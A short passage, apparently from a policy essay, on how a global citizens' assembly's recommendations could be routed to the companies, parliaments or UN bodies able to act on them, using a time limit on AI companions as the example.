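No single body could carry out all of a global assembly's recommendations. For example, if the assembly recommended a time limit for AI companions, a company could change its own product, a parliament could make the limit compulsory in one country, and the UN could mostly encourage others to follow. The organisers could address each recommendation to the body able to act on it. Before the assembly first meets, they could ask those bodies to promise a reply by a fixed date.
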